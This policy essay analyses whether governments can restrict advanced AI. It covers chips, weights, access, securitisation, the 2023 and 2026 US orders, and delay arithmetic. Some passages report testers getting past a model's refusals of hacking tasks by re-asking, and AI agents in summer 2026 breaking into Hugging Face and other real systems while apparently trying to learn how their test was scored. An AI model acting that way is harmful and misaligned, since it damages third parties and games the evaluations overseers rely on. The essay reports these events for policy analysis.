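# Can AI be locked down? Security fears, restrictive controls and what they achieve

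## What locking down AI means, and the argument against it

Locking down AI is a loose name for government measures that limit who may build, hold or use the most capable AI systems. The usual motive is security, as officials worry that terrorists, criminals or a rival state will use the technology for purposes such as breaking into computer networks or designing a pathogen. The measures range from limits on selling computer chips abroad to rules on who may log in to a chatbot. For example, in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two strongest models. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown called this step unprecedented.

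The general policy behind such measures is nonproliferation, a term from nuclear weapons policy. It aims to reduce harm by keeping a capability away from people who would misuse it. The usual alternative is resilience, which means preparing for a capability that will spread.

Critics of lockdown tend to argue both that frightened governments will restrict far more than they need to and that the technology will get out anyway. Either claim could be right without the other, but understanding why requires knowing what there is to restrict.

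### From chips to a working model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Making one takes chips, data and considerable expertise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides the work into stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous quantity of text, images and other material. They then pre-train the model, which is a network of connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. When the model gets an example wrong, the training program adjusts the weights so that the model does slightly better next time, and it repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. A run lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this requires, and its size is why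 people who want to control AI are interested in chips.

The next stage, post-training, is shorter and needs less computing but more human labour. People show the model good answers, reward it for useful ones and train it to refuse harmful requests.

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers. Anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. A frontier model is therefore very expensive to make but very cheap to copy, and most disputes about control eventually come back to that fact.

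A finished model can be hosted or open-weight. A hosted model stays on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, and users reach it over the internet. The company can filter requests, watch for abuse, ban accounts or withdraw the model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. The benefits include privacy, low cost and freedom from a supplier who might suddenly change the product. But the UK government's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publication is permanent, because copies circulate on private machines, and that users can often retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Sometimes retraining is unnecessary. When the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

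Developers can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs an existing model to learn from, so it cannot advance the frontier, but it can spread a closed model's abilities to other models.

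### Four things a government can hold

A government that wants to restrict AI has four things to take hold of: chips, weights, access and knowledge.

Chips are the most tangible of them. They are heavy, few companies make them, and shipments have to cross a border. Governments usually restrict them through export controls, which require a licence before an item, software or technology goes to a foreign country or person.

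Weights are harder to control, because a file can be sent across a border in seconds. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a US rule from January 2025 that covered advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models but exempted any weights that a developer had published. The exemption was perhaps unavoidable, because there is little left to license after publication. However, Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

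Access means permission to use a hosted model, and the June 2026 order was a control on access. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that the order was new because the Commerce Department extended laws about transfers of sensitive technology to cover mere use. A provider has firm control over a machine in its own building, but much less over who is actually using the model.

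Knowledge covers research papers, code and engineers' expertise. US law already has a tool for controlling it, the deemed export rule, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

### The argument in premises

The case against lockdown runs roughly as follows.

1. AI in the wrong hands could do great harm.
2. Governments that fear this harm will restrict the technology.
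3. Their restrictions will reach further than the threat warrants.
4. The capability will spread anyway.
5. So society pays for the restrictions and gets no containment in return.

Most participants in the debate accept the opening premise, and the evidence for it has grown. AISI has a simulated corporate network where a full attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. A real company would be a harder target because the simulation has no active defenders, but the result is still worrying.

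The second premise describes a tendency, and the record is mixed. Uren reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (July 2026) that the American and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to restrict open-weight models. But Zhou reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) that, by mid-October, the United States had still not put the Chinese companies that publish such models on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over claims that they had distilled American models.

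The third premise depends on the size of the threat, and the useful measure of that is marginal risk, which is the harm a model makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the software flaws behind the June order were minor and that other public models could find them too. If so, the marginal risk was close to nothing. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, and the letter it received gave no details of the government's concern.

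A cautious reader might reasonably hesitate to rely on the fourth premise as it stands, because "anyway" leaves open whether a capability will spread in five weeks or five years. The conclusion follows only if the time before it spreads is too short to be useful to anyone.

### Howard's essay of 2023

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made an early and unusually full version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Howard (2023) was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licences to develop them. He wrote in July 2023, when the best open models were still clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4.

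Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer or a pen. The only way to prevent misuse is therefore to keep people away from the model itself and offer them a narrow service instead. But then the few who have the full model hold far more power than everyone else, and everyone else has a strong reason to get it. Some will bribe or steal, and others will pay for a training run, which Howard put at about $100 million, within reach of any large company and most governments. Howard argues that limits on computing would not stop them either, since volunteers could link their gaming machines over the internet, and a state would have to police personal computers to prevent that. Howard would rather regulate use: hold people liable for the harm they do, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure,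 and harden the infrastructure.

Howard calls the attempt at control "pointless and ineffective", but also predicts that it will concentrate power so badly that society may not survive it. These claims are in tension, because controls that everyone could get around would not concentrate power. Howard's answer is that big companies, governments and organised crime will get the full model anyway, while people who obey the rules will be limited to the narrow service. That is coherent and quite plausible, but it concedes that controls do affect some people, so the question becomes who can get around them.

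Parts of the essay now look dated. Howard wrote that "We have time" and cited a forecast of a less than 1% chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043. By April 2026 AISI was recording some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. The remark about gaming machines has held up somewhat better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that decentralised training has made many projects less dependent on huge data centres, though pre-training a frontier model still takes tens of thousands of chips.

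### Two claims, four combinations

The claim that governments will over-restrict AI, with drawbacks out of proportion to the risk, is different from the claim that restrictions will fail to contain the capability. People confuse the two partly because the same fact can support both. If a rival product already does what the restricted model does, the restriction was unnecessary and did not contain the capability.

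Both claims may be true of a given control. Michael Aaron Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that both were true of the June order, since GPT-5.5 stayed available throughout and American defenders lost one of their better tools.

A government may also over-restrict AI and succeed in keeping it contained. If a licensing system kept strong models inside five companies, Howard's fear of concentrated power would apply in full. A critic who objects only that controls fail to contain the technology would have no argument against such a system.

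Even a measured control can fail, and one example comes from a company rather than a government. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations, so that defenders could get a head start. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says the approach seemed responsible, but that within weeks two security firms got comparable results on the same software with older, freely available models. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because searching code already known to be faulty is easier than finding the fault first. The danger also remains when a control fails. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner shares the doubts about long-term control but complains that many opponents stop there, as if showing that a policy won't work had dealt with the threat.

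Finally, a control can be both proportionate and effective, at least for a while. Even Cody, who thinks trying to contain a model is hopeless, accepts that limits on chip-making machines have slowed China.

The claim that governments will over-restrict would also be false if they did too little, which would be a bad outcome. The two claims are logically separate, but leaky controls can lead to over-restriction. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argue that a government determined to prevent misuse will find chip controls inadequate, then restrict open-weight models, and then require licences for hosted ones. On this account, a leaky control is dangerous because officials respond to the leak by tightening restrictions. This is a prediction about politics, and a government could instead accept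 the leak and work on preparing for misuse.

### Who the control is meant to stop

"The wrong hands" covers at least three quite different actors, and they need different things.

A lone individual can't train a frontier model but can download and run one that someone else has trained. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models as capable as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models often tune them to score well on benchmarks. Chip controls are therefore irrelevant to this person, who only needs someone to have published the weights of a sufficiently capable model.

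A criminal group needs access to AI, preferably cheap and steady. It can open accounts with a hosted service under a false identity, rent servers to run an open-weight model, or buy ready-made AI attack tools. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* mentions underground marketplaces that sell such tools. Price is no great obstacle. One long run of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

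A rival state that wants to keep up at the frontier without depending on foreign suppliers needs its own training run. That takes a very large number of chips, plus data and skilled engineers, so export controls on chips can hinder it. Toner distinguishes between policies with a frontier target, which are meant to affect who can build the most advanced systems of the day, and policies with a fixed-capability target. The latter are meant to keep one particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from everybody dangerous. Chip controls are a realistic tool for the frontier target but useless for stopping an individual with eight processors.

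States can take the cheap routes as well. Cody recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-backed group posed as a security firm to use the company's hosted coding tool against about 30 organisations. The three actors are also connected, because when a company in a rival state trains a strong model and gives it away, individuals and criminal groups get it too. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) places within one generation of the American frontier. A chip control aimed at the state may therefore incidentally determine when individuals and criminal groups get such a model.

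### Delay as the measure of success

Restrictions can rarely keep an AI capability out of others' hands permanently. Toner explains why with a chart of costs. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Nuclear weapons are different because they depend on enriched uranium, which has stayed hard to make. Toner asks the reader to imagine that a bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by monitoring enrichment plants and end up monitoring anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

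A fairer test of a control is how long it delays a given actor from obtaining a capability. If the actor would get the capability on date T₀ without the control and on T₁ with it, the delay is T₁ − T₀.

The delay a control causes is different from the gap between closed and open models. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models did about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. Part of that gap would exist without any government controls, because followers need time to catch up and companies have commercial reasons to keep their weights private. Suppose the gap would have been five months and a chip control stretches it to eight. The control has then caused a delay of only three months, but this is hard to measure in practice because nobody observes T₀, which is the five months in this example.

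A three-month delay may help a lot or not at all, depending on whether defenders use the time to repair the systems at risk. Its value also depends on who is delayed. A chip control might set a rival state back two years but not slow a teenager with a gaming computer at all, so anyone who says that the control works, or that it doesn't, has to specify against whom.

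## Telling a measured security response from an overreaction

Even a control that causes a long delay may be an overreaction, so the claim that frightened governments will restrict AI too much needs separate evidence. People who make this claim usually have in mind a mechanism by which fear leads to restriction. At least five have been proposed, and they don't all lead to the same predictions.

### How fear could become restriction

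Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the idea of securitisation in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They argue that nothing is a security issue by nature. An issue becomes one when somebody with authority declares that it threatens the survival of something people value, such as the state or the economy, and an audience accepts this. Leaders can then claim powers that they would be denied if the issue went through the usual debates, votes and courts. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a guide to the theory, gives the example of road accidents, which kill far more people each year than terrorists do but, unlike terrorism, have not led governments to suspend civil rights.

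For AI, this predicts that restrictions will come by executive order or emergency power rather than by ordinary legislation, soon after officials start talking about survival, but it doesn't predict what the restrictions will be. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which words tended to appear close to "safety" in official texts on AI from the EU, the United States and China. The strongest link was with health in the European texts, robustness in the American ones and stability in the Chinese ones. Guo and Zhang connect these patterns to three different kinds of rule: product certification in Europe, risk management sector by sector in America, and control of what AI services generate in China. Word patterns don't show what officials enforce, but the study suggests that we shouldn't assume security talk leads to any one policy. If officials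 see a rival country's lead in AI as the threat to survival, the exceptional measure might be to scrap safety rules at home rather than add restrictions.

A second mechanism is that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how this habit can spread alarm through a society. After a striking event, some people voice alarm. Others, who know little about the subject, take the alarm as information, and still others join in because dissent would look bad. Each new voice makes the danger easier to call to mind, so it seems more likely. Activists, companies and officials can start such a cascade on purpose. One of the damaging mistakes Kuran and Sunstein discuss is the American scare over Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples. But they also say that these campaigns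 often do good by forcing debate on long-ignored problems.

Once a danger is vivid, its probability seems to have little effect on how people respond. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports an experiment in which people said what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in water. When the description was vivid, the sum did not change even if the risk was ten times larger. In another experiment, people wanted the same payment for a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as for a certain one. People who neglect probability may also treat a real risk as if it did not exist, as Sunstein (2002) points out in *Probability Neglect*. We should therefore expect very little response until some vivid event, and then a response that has little to do with the odds. These experiments were on individuals, and a government with analysts might do better,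 though Sunstein and Zeckhauser doubt it because governments answer to the same public.

Blame gives officials a reason to be cautious even when they know the odds. Suppose that releasing a model would bring benefits worth B to the public, but with probability p would cause a disaster with harm H. The public gains from the release if B is greater than pH. But if the official who approves it would get a share b of the blame for a disaster and only a share c of the credit for the benefits, that official will approve only if B is greater than (b/c) × pH. If b is twenty times c, the benefits have to be more than twenty times the expected harm. People rarely complain about missing out on a medicine that a blocked model would have helped to discover. We should therefore expect slow approvals and long holds wherever an official must approve a release. The effect is probably weaker for AI than for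 medicines, though, because companies that lose money from a blocked release complain loudly, and an official can also be blamed for letting China win.

In *Crisis and Leviathan*, the economist Robert Higgs argues that wars and depressions wore down the traditional barriers to the growth of the US government, with effects that lasted after the fear had passed. *Wake Up to the Law of the Ratchet* (Hanke and Higgs, 2001) describes how a government in an emergency passes laws, creates agencies and enlarges budgets, and how many of these changes turn out to be permanent. But when *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?* (Holcombe, 1993) examined US spending since 1800, allowing for war costs and for the tendency of one year's budget to resemble the last, it could clearly identify only two ratchets, from the First World War and the Great Depression. That study tested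 spending, and controls on AI cost the government very little, so legal powers are a better place to look for a ratchet. They offer at least one example. When President Biden wanted American cloud companies to report foreigners who trained large models on their machines, his order (Federal Register, 2023) relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in April 2015.

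Finally, some people may profit from the rules. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, made this argument about AI in a June 2023 essay. He borrowed an economists' story about the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, which Baptists supported because they thought drink was wicked and bootleggers supported because they sold it illegally. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win, because sincere reformers make the rules look well-intentioned while the bootleggers shape the details. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate* (Confino, 2023) quotes him saying that big AI companies want "a government-protected cartel" against start-ups and open-source software. Andreessen had interests of his own, as an investor in start-ups and a director of Meta. If he is right, the largest developers should ask for the rules, and the rules should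 hurt them less than they hurt everyone else.

### Four tests of overreaction

None of these mechanisms shows that a given restriction is excessive, because the government's fear may be justified. Even Andreessen concedes that a moral panic can start from a legitimate concern and that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. It is better to judge a control by examining the control itself than the fear behind it, and four questions help with this.

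1. Does the restricted item allow harm that existing tools don't? This is the test of marginal risk.
2. Are the people the control binds the people whom the government fears, or at least people who can stop them?
3. Has the government given reasons that a court, a legislature or an outside expert could check?
4. Is there a way out, such as an expiry date, a regular review or a standard that a developer can meet?

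President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is a useful test case because its best-known control was a numerical threshold. The order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing a "dual-use foundation model". Roughly, this meant a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, or deceiving the people who are supposed to control it. Because it is hard to predict which models will have these abilities, the order used training compute as a proxy. Until Commerce set other criteria, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

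Companies above the threshold had to report their training plans, who owned and held the model's weights, how they protected them, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model behave dangerously. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, so the two thresholds were meant to cover roughly the same few projects.

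The threshold is a poor measure of marginal risk because it counts the computation used to train a model, not the danger the model poses. It would cover a harmless model trained with 10^26 operations but might miss a small model distilled from a dangerous one. The problem gets worse with time, because the cost of matching a given level of ability keeps falling, as Toner's chart shows. But the order only required a report, and did not stop anyone from training, selling or publishing a model. A crude threshold is tolerable when a false alarm only leads to some paperwork, though it would be a very bad basis for a ban. The reports would also have given the government some information about marginal risk, since they covered tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to get or found exploitable flaws in software.

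The order's requirements only partly matched the threats behind it. The concern was about terrorists, hackers and the models themselves, but the rules applied to developers and the owners of big computers. They would not have affected a criminal group that rents a chatbot. Developers are still the right people to ask about what a model can do, and the questions about how they guarded the weights were directly relevant to theft. The separate plan for cloud companies fit the threat more closely, because it concerned foreign customers who might train a model for cyberattacks.

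Most of the order's reasoning could be checked. It named the harms it was meant to prevent and its legal basis, the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. A company could tell from its own records whether it had to report. But the order doesn't explain why the threshold was 10^26 rather than 10^25 or 10^27, and it is fair to ask whether Congress meant a law about defence production to cover a chatbot's test results.

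Commerce had to update the technical conditions regularly, so the reporting threshold could have moved as computing got cheaper. But the reporting duty had no expiry date, and a developer could not escape it by showing that its model was harmless. This looks like a measured control, though its trigger was crude and its provisions for lifting it were weak. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was much less well justified. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* complains that the government had no formal testing process behind the order and no agreed threshold for what was too dangerous.

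### From the 2023 order to the turn of 2026

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. An order published in the Federal Register (2025) at the end of that month required three presidential advisers to review all the policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under the 2023 order. If fear produced restrictions that only ever grew, later governments should have built on that order. Higgs's theory is about what remains after a crisis, and the new administration ordered this review to find what remained and deal with it.

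A year of deregulation followed. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, though it never became law. The administration rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 rule on exports of chips and model weights. Fear of China contributed to all of these moves against regulation.

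The events of this period also weaken the bootlegger theory. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and other executives went to Congress, and many of them called for regulation, which Andreessen found suspicious. By March 2025 OpenAI was telling the government that state rules could undermine national security, and Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. The companies stopped asking for regulation once a friendlier government was in office, which is hard to explain if large companies are the main force behind regulation. Andreessen may still have been right about their motives, if they had only ever wanted rules that suited them.

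In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In early May, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) said that the White House was considering a government review of models before release, and that this would be more intrusive than the reporting duty the White House had repealed. In early June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order. Within weeks, the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's strongest models, and OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners.

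Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called this an overreaction in remarks to Politico repeated in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). He argued that because officials had dismissed the risks, they had not hired the experts or done the preparation that a careful review needs. When the danger arrived, they were left with a system he described as "almost vibes-based". Khan had helped to make the policy that Trump tore up, which is a reason to discount his view somewhat. But his argument fits what Sunstein says about probability neglect, in which the same person first ignores a risk and then can think of nothing else. Trump was president throughout, so a change of party can't explain the shift.

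Fear is less certain to have been the motive in June. The government already had a bad relationship with Anthropic, and Transformer wrote that it was hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. The pressure on OpenAI about two weeks later suggests that a grudge was not the only motive. Either way, the first companies to suffer were two of the biggest in the industry, the opposite of what the bootlegger story predicts. According to PYMNTS, some people in the industry had begun to miss Biden-style regulation.

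### The break-ins of summer 2026

A better test of the link between vivid events and policy came soon afterwards, when AI agents began breaking into real computer systems. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had taken part, and that their main aim was apparently to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own models between late July and early September. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

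The federal response to these events was no harsher than the response to the June report of a way around one model's safeguards, though the events were far more dramatic and Kuran and Sunstein's logic would predict a harsher one. On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). Two weeks later he signed voluntary commitments with AI companies. Six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the break-ins influenced the commitments. The effect is clearer in California, which sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. The state argued that the attack was a foreseeable result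 of poor safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

Audits and lawsuits are also a sensible response to this danger. The agents were running inside their own developers' tests, and nobody had stolen the models or misused them from abroad as a customer. Restricting who may buy a chip or open an account would therefore have done nothing, but requiring developers to check their own work might have helped.

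### When rivalry leads to too little regulation

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that security fears mostly weaken regulation rather than lead to too much of it. Each country believes that slowing down would let its rival win, so it gives up safety oversight for speed, and both countries end up less safe. Abiri calls this trade the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it makes sense only if a country's lead lasts, regulation slows innovation substantially, and the extra speed improves security more than the lost oversight harms it.

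Abiri rejects all three. The argument about the lead is the best supported, because the measured gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. The claim that good regulation often helps innovation is weaker, because much of the research behind it concerns environmental rules, and a car maker adapting to an emissions limit is in a different position from a laboratory waiting for permission to release a model. Abiri's use of rapid diffusion is unusual, since opponents of lockdown cite it to show that restricting AI is pointless. Abiri argues instead that it makes forgoing regulation pointless, because the lead will vanish anyway and the safety rules will be gone.

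Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and AI safety organisations have used talk of an arms race and of speculative catastrophe to justify lower safety standards for military AI than defence systems normally have to meet. If so, the same fears can make a government too strict about who gets a model and, at the same time, too lax about how its own forces use it.

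China's AI rules can be read as a measured response or as an overreaction. China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended the requirement to public chatbots in 2023. Loesel says that regulators then began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's politics, which turned a light registration duty into a licensing requirement. Abiri points out that the final 2023 rules dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft, in part to help Chinese companies compete, but admits that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial. Loesel and Abiri may both be right, if regulators relaxed the written rules but applied them more strictly.

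Europe has also moved towards less regulation, or at least later regulation. An amendment to the EU's AI Act came into force in July 2026, during the same summer that the US government was restricting the country's best models. It postponed the Act's most demanding rules, the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It also added a narrow ban on apps that make fake nude pictures of people, which nearly everyone dislikes.

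Abiri's theory still does not easily explain June 2026. A government that cared only about speed would not have held back its own leading companies, and the risk analysts at RANE warned that doing so could hand a victory to Chinese competitors. Rivalry is evidently a reason both to free American developers from safety duties and to keep their products away from foreigners. Which course the government takes seems to depend on what has most recently frightened its leaders.

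### A ratchet or a swing

Controls ratchet if they tighten in a crisis and then settle at a higher level than before, and they swing if they return to roughly where they started or go past it. By that definition, US federal AI policy from 2023 to 2026 looks like a swing. The government introduced a reporting duty and then removed it completely, spent more than a year trying to stop the states from regulating, and then imposed controls stricter than any that Biden had tried. It soon began to loosen even these, partly lifting the export controls on Anthropic before the end of June. Three years is a short period, and Higgs was writing about changes over a century, so this is only evidence against a ratchet in AI policy so far.

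This is partly because nearly all of the federal controls so far have been orders, letters and informal pressure, which are easy to impose without good reasons and also easy to drop. A president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature, while repealing a statute takes a majority in Congress.

Precedents are the most likely exception. Transformer argues that the June order established that a company needs the government's permission to release a frontier model, regardless of the statutes. Lifting the order doesn't erase the claim of power behind it, just as the 2015 cyber emergency was still available to Biden eight years later. Loesel fears that whichever administration inherits such a power will use it for its own ends. The swing will be complete if a future president who dislikes regulation gives up that claim or a court rejects it. But if the claim survives a period when nobody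 is especially afraid of AI, Higgs will have been right on the most important point.

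## Estimating how long a capability can be held back

Even a justified control may delay a capability too briefly to be worth its drawbacks. The delay has to be estimated, because nobody can observe when an actor would have got the capability without the control. The simplest method is to estimate when an actor with a limited budget will be able to afford its own training run. A better estimate also allows for theft, published weights and other shortcuts.

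### Waiting for the price to fall

Suppose a company spends C dollars on training the first model with some dangerous ability, and a group that wants the same ability has only B dollars. The group can wait for the cost of matching that model to fall. If it halves every h months, the cost will be C/2 after h months, C/4 after 2h months, and so on. The group can afford its own model once the cost has halved log₂(C/B) times, so the wait is:

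h × log₂(C/B) months

If a model cost $500 million to build, a group with $5 million can't build its equivalent until the cost falls to a hundredth of its original level, which takes about 6.6 halvings. The group waits about 53 months if the cost halves every eight months, or about 27 if it halves every four.

Because the wait depends on the logarithm of the budget, extra money shortens it less than one might expect. A group with $50 million has ten times the budget of a group with $5 million but still waits half as long. The same is true of controls that make computing more expensive. If smuggling doubles the price a group pays for chips, costs must halve once more before it can afford the capability, which adds eight months in the slow case and only four in the fast one. Rapid progress therefore shortens both the wait and the delay a control can add.

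The result depends heavily on h, and the best evidence on h is a few years old. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, collected figures on the two main reasons training gets cheaper. The computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these rates imply that the cost of training to that accuracy halved about every six and a half months.

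Estimates from actual prices are similar. Training a model to that accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which implies that the cost halved about every seven months. If h is six and a half months, the group in the example waits about 43 months.

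Applying that figure to a frontier model of 2026 would be risky, because the estimates come from image classifiers and one early language model, and the rate has varied before. According to an older estimate that Pilz and colleagues cite, better algorithms halved the computing needed for the same kind of task only about every fifteen months between 2012 and 2019. It is safer to run the calculation with several values of h and see whether the policy still makes sense.

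The formula also assumes that the group's budget never grows. If the budget doubles every two years, as large developers' budgets were doing, the 53-month wait shrinks to about 40 months. The wait could also be longer than the formula suggests, because the formula counts only computing. As Pilz and colleagues point out, plenty of computing doesn't guarantee a powerful model without skilled researchers to use it.

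### Why the leaders can stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues explain why the leading companies can keep their advantage even if everyone can eventually afford today's best model. When training becomes more efficient, a small developer can afford a model that was previously out of reach, which they call the access effect. But the largest developer can use the same improvement to train a stronger model on its old budget, which they call the performance effect. By the time an individual can train a model with one dangerous ability, a mid-sized company will have had such a model for a while, and the largest developer may have discovered another dangerous ability.

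The lead can even grow, because the largest developers have increased their budgets. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. These developers have also become more secretive. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023. An outsider who can't use the newest methods faces a longer halving time than an insider, so the formula may need a different h for each.

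A lead shrinks when there is little left to improve. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on the task now brings little advantage. The same may be true of some dangerous tasks, where improving a model that can already do the harm would make little difference.

### Several routes at once

Few people who want a frontier model will wait four years to train one if they can steal it or download something similar. To allow for this, suppose an actor has several routes to a capability, each with a constant chance of succeeding in any short period. If theft were the only route and had a monthly rate of 1/36, it would take 36 months on average. The actor needs only one route to succeed, so the rates add, and the expected wait is one divided by their sum.

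In an invented example, theft has a rate of 1/36 per month, independent development 1/9 and open release 1/6. These rates add up to 11/36, so the expected wait is 36/11, or about 3.3 months. The table shows what happens when a government closes some of the routes completely.

| Routes closed | Expected wait | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 months | none |
| Theft | 3.6 months | about 10 days |
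| Independent development | 5.1 months | 1.9 months |
| Open release | 7.2 months | 3.9 months |
| Theft and open release | 9 months | 5.7 months |

Perfectly securing a company's weights would delay the spread of a capability by only about ten days here, because models published by other developers would usually provide it first. If open release had already ended, the same security would add 1.8 months, because theft would then more often be the first way the capability spread. Someone who evaluates each control alone could therefore reject several that would be worthwhile together.

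The time also varies widely around the average, so a defender who plans on having 3.3 months will often have less. With these rates, there is about a 26% chance that the actor gets the capability within the first month and a 16% chance that it takes more than six.

The calculation rests on some doubtful assumptions. It uses a constant rate for independent development, although the falling cost of training should make such development steadily easier. It also treats the routes as independent of one another, but a spy agency that can no longer download a model might put more effort into stealing one, and a single leak might help rival developers as well as thieves. Finally, it assumes that whatever arrives first is good enough, but a model that can find software flaws may still be poor at carrying out a whole attack.

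### Who waits longest

The people a government wants to stop are seldom the only ones who have to wait. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, applies the arithmetic of competing routes to defenders as well as attackers. In the model, a laboratory already has an AI system that is useful for both attack and defence, and has four options:

- keep the system hosted and control who uses it
- give it to selected defenders first and publish the weights later
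- publish the weights now with safeguards
- publish them now with almost no safeguards

Commey then considers three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies; opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get; and the many organisations that defend themselves. A state agency can steal weights, copy a hosted model by distillation or buy access through a middleman, and defenders with few resources often can't. Commey therefore starts by assuming that, under restriction, a sophisticated adversary takes 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and a defender takes 1.43 years.

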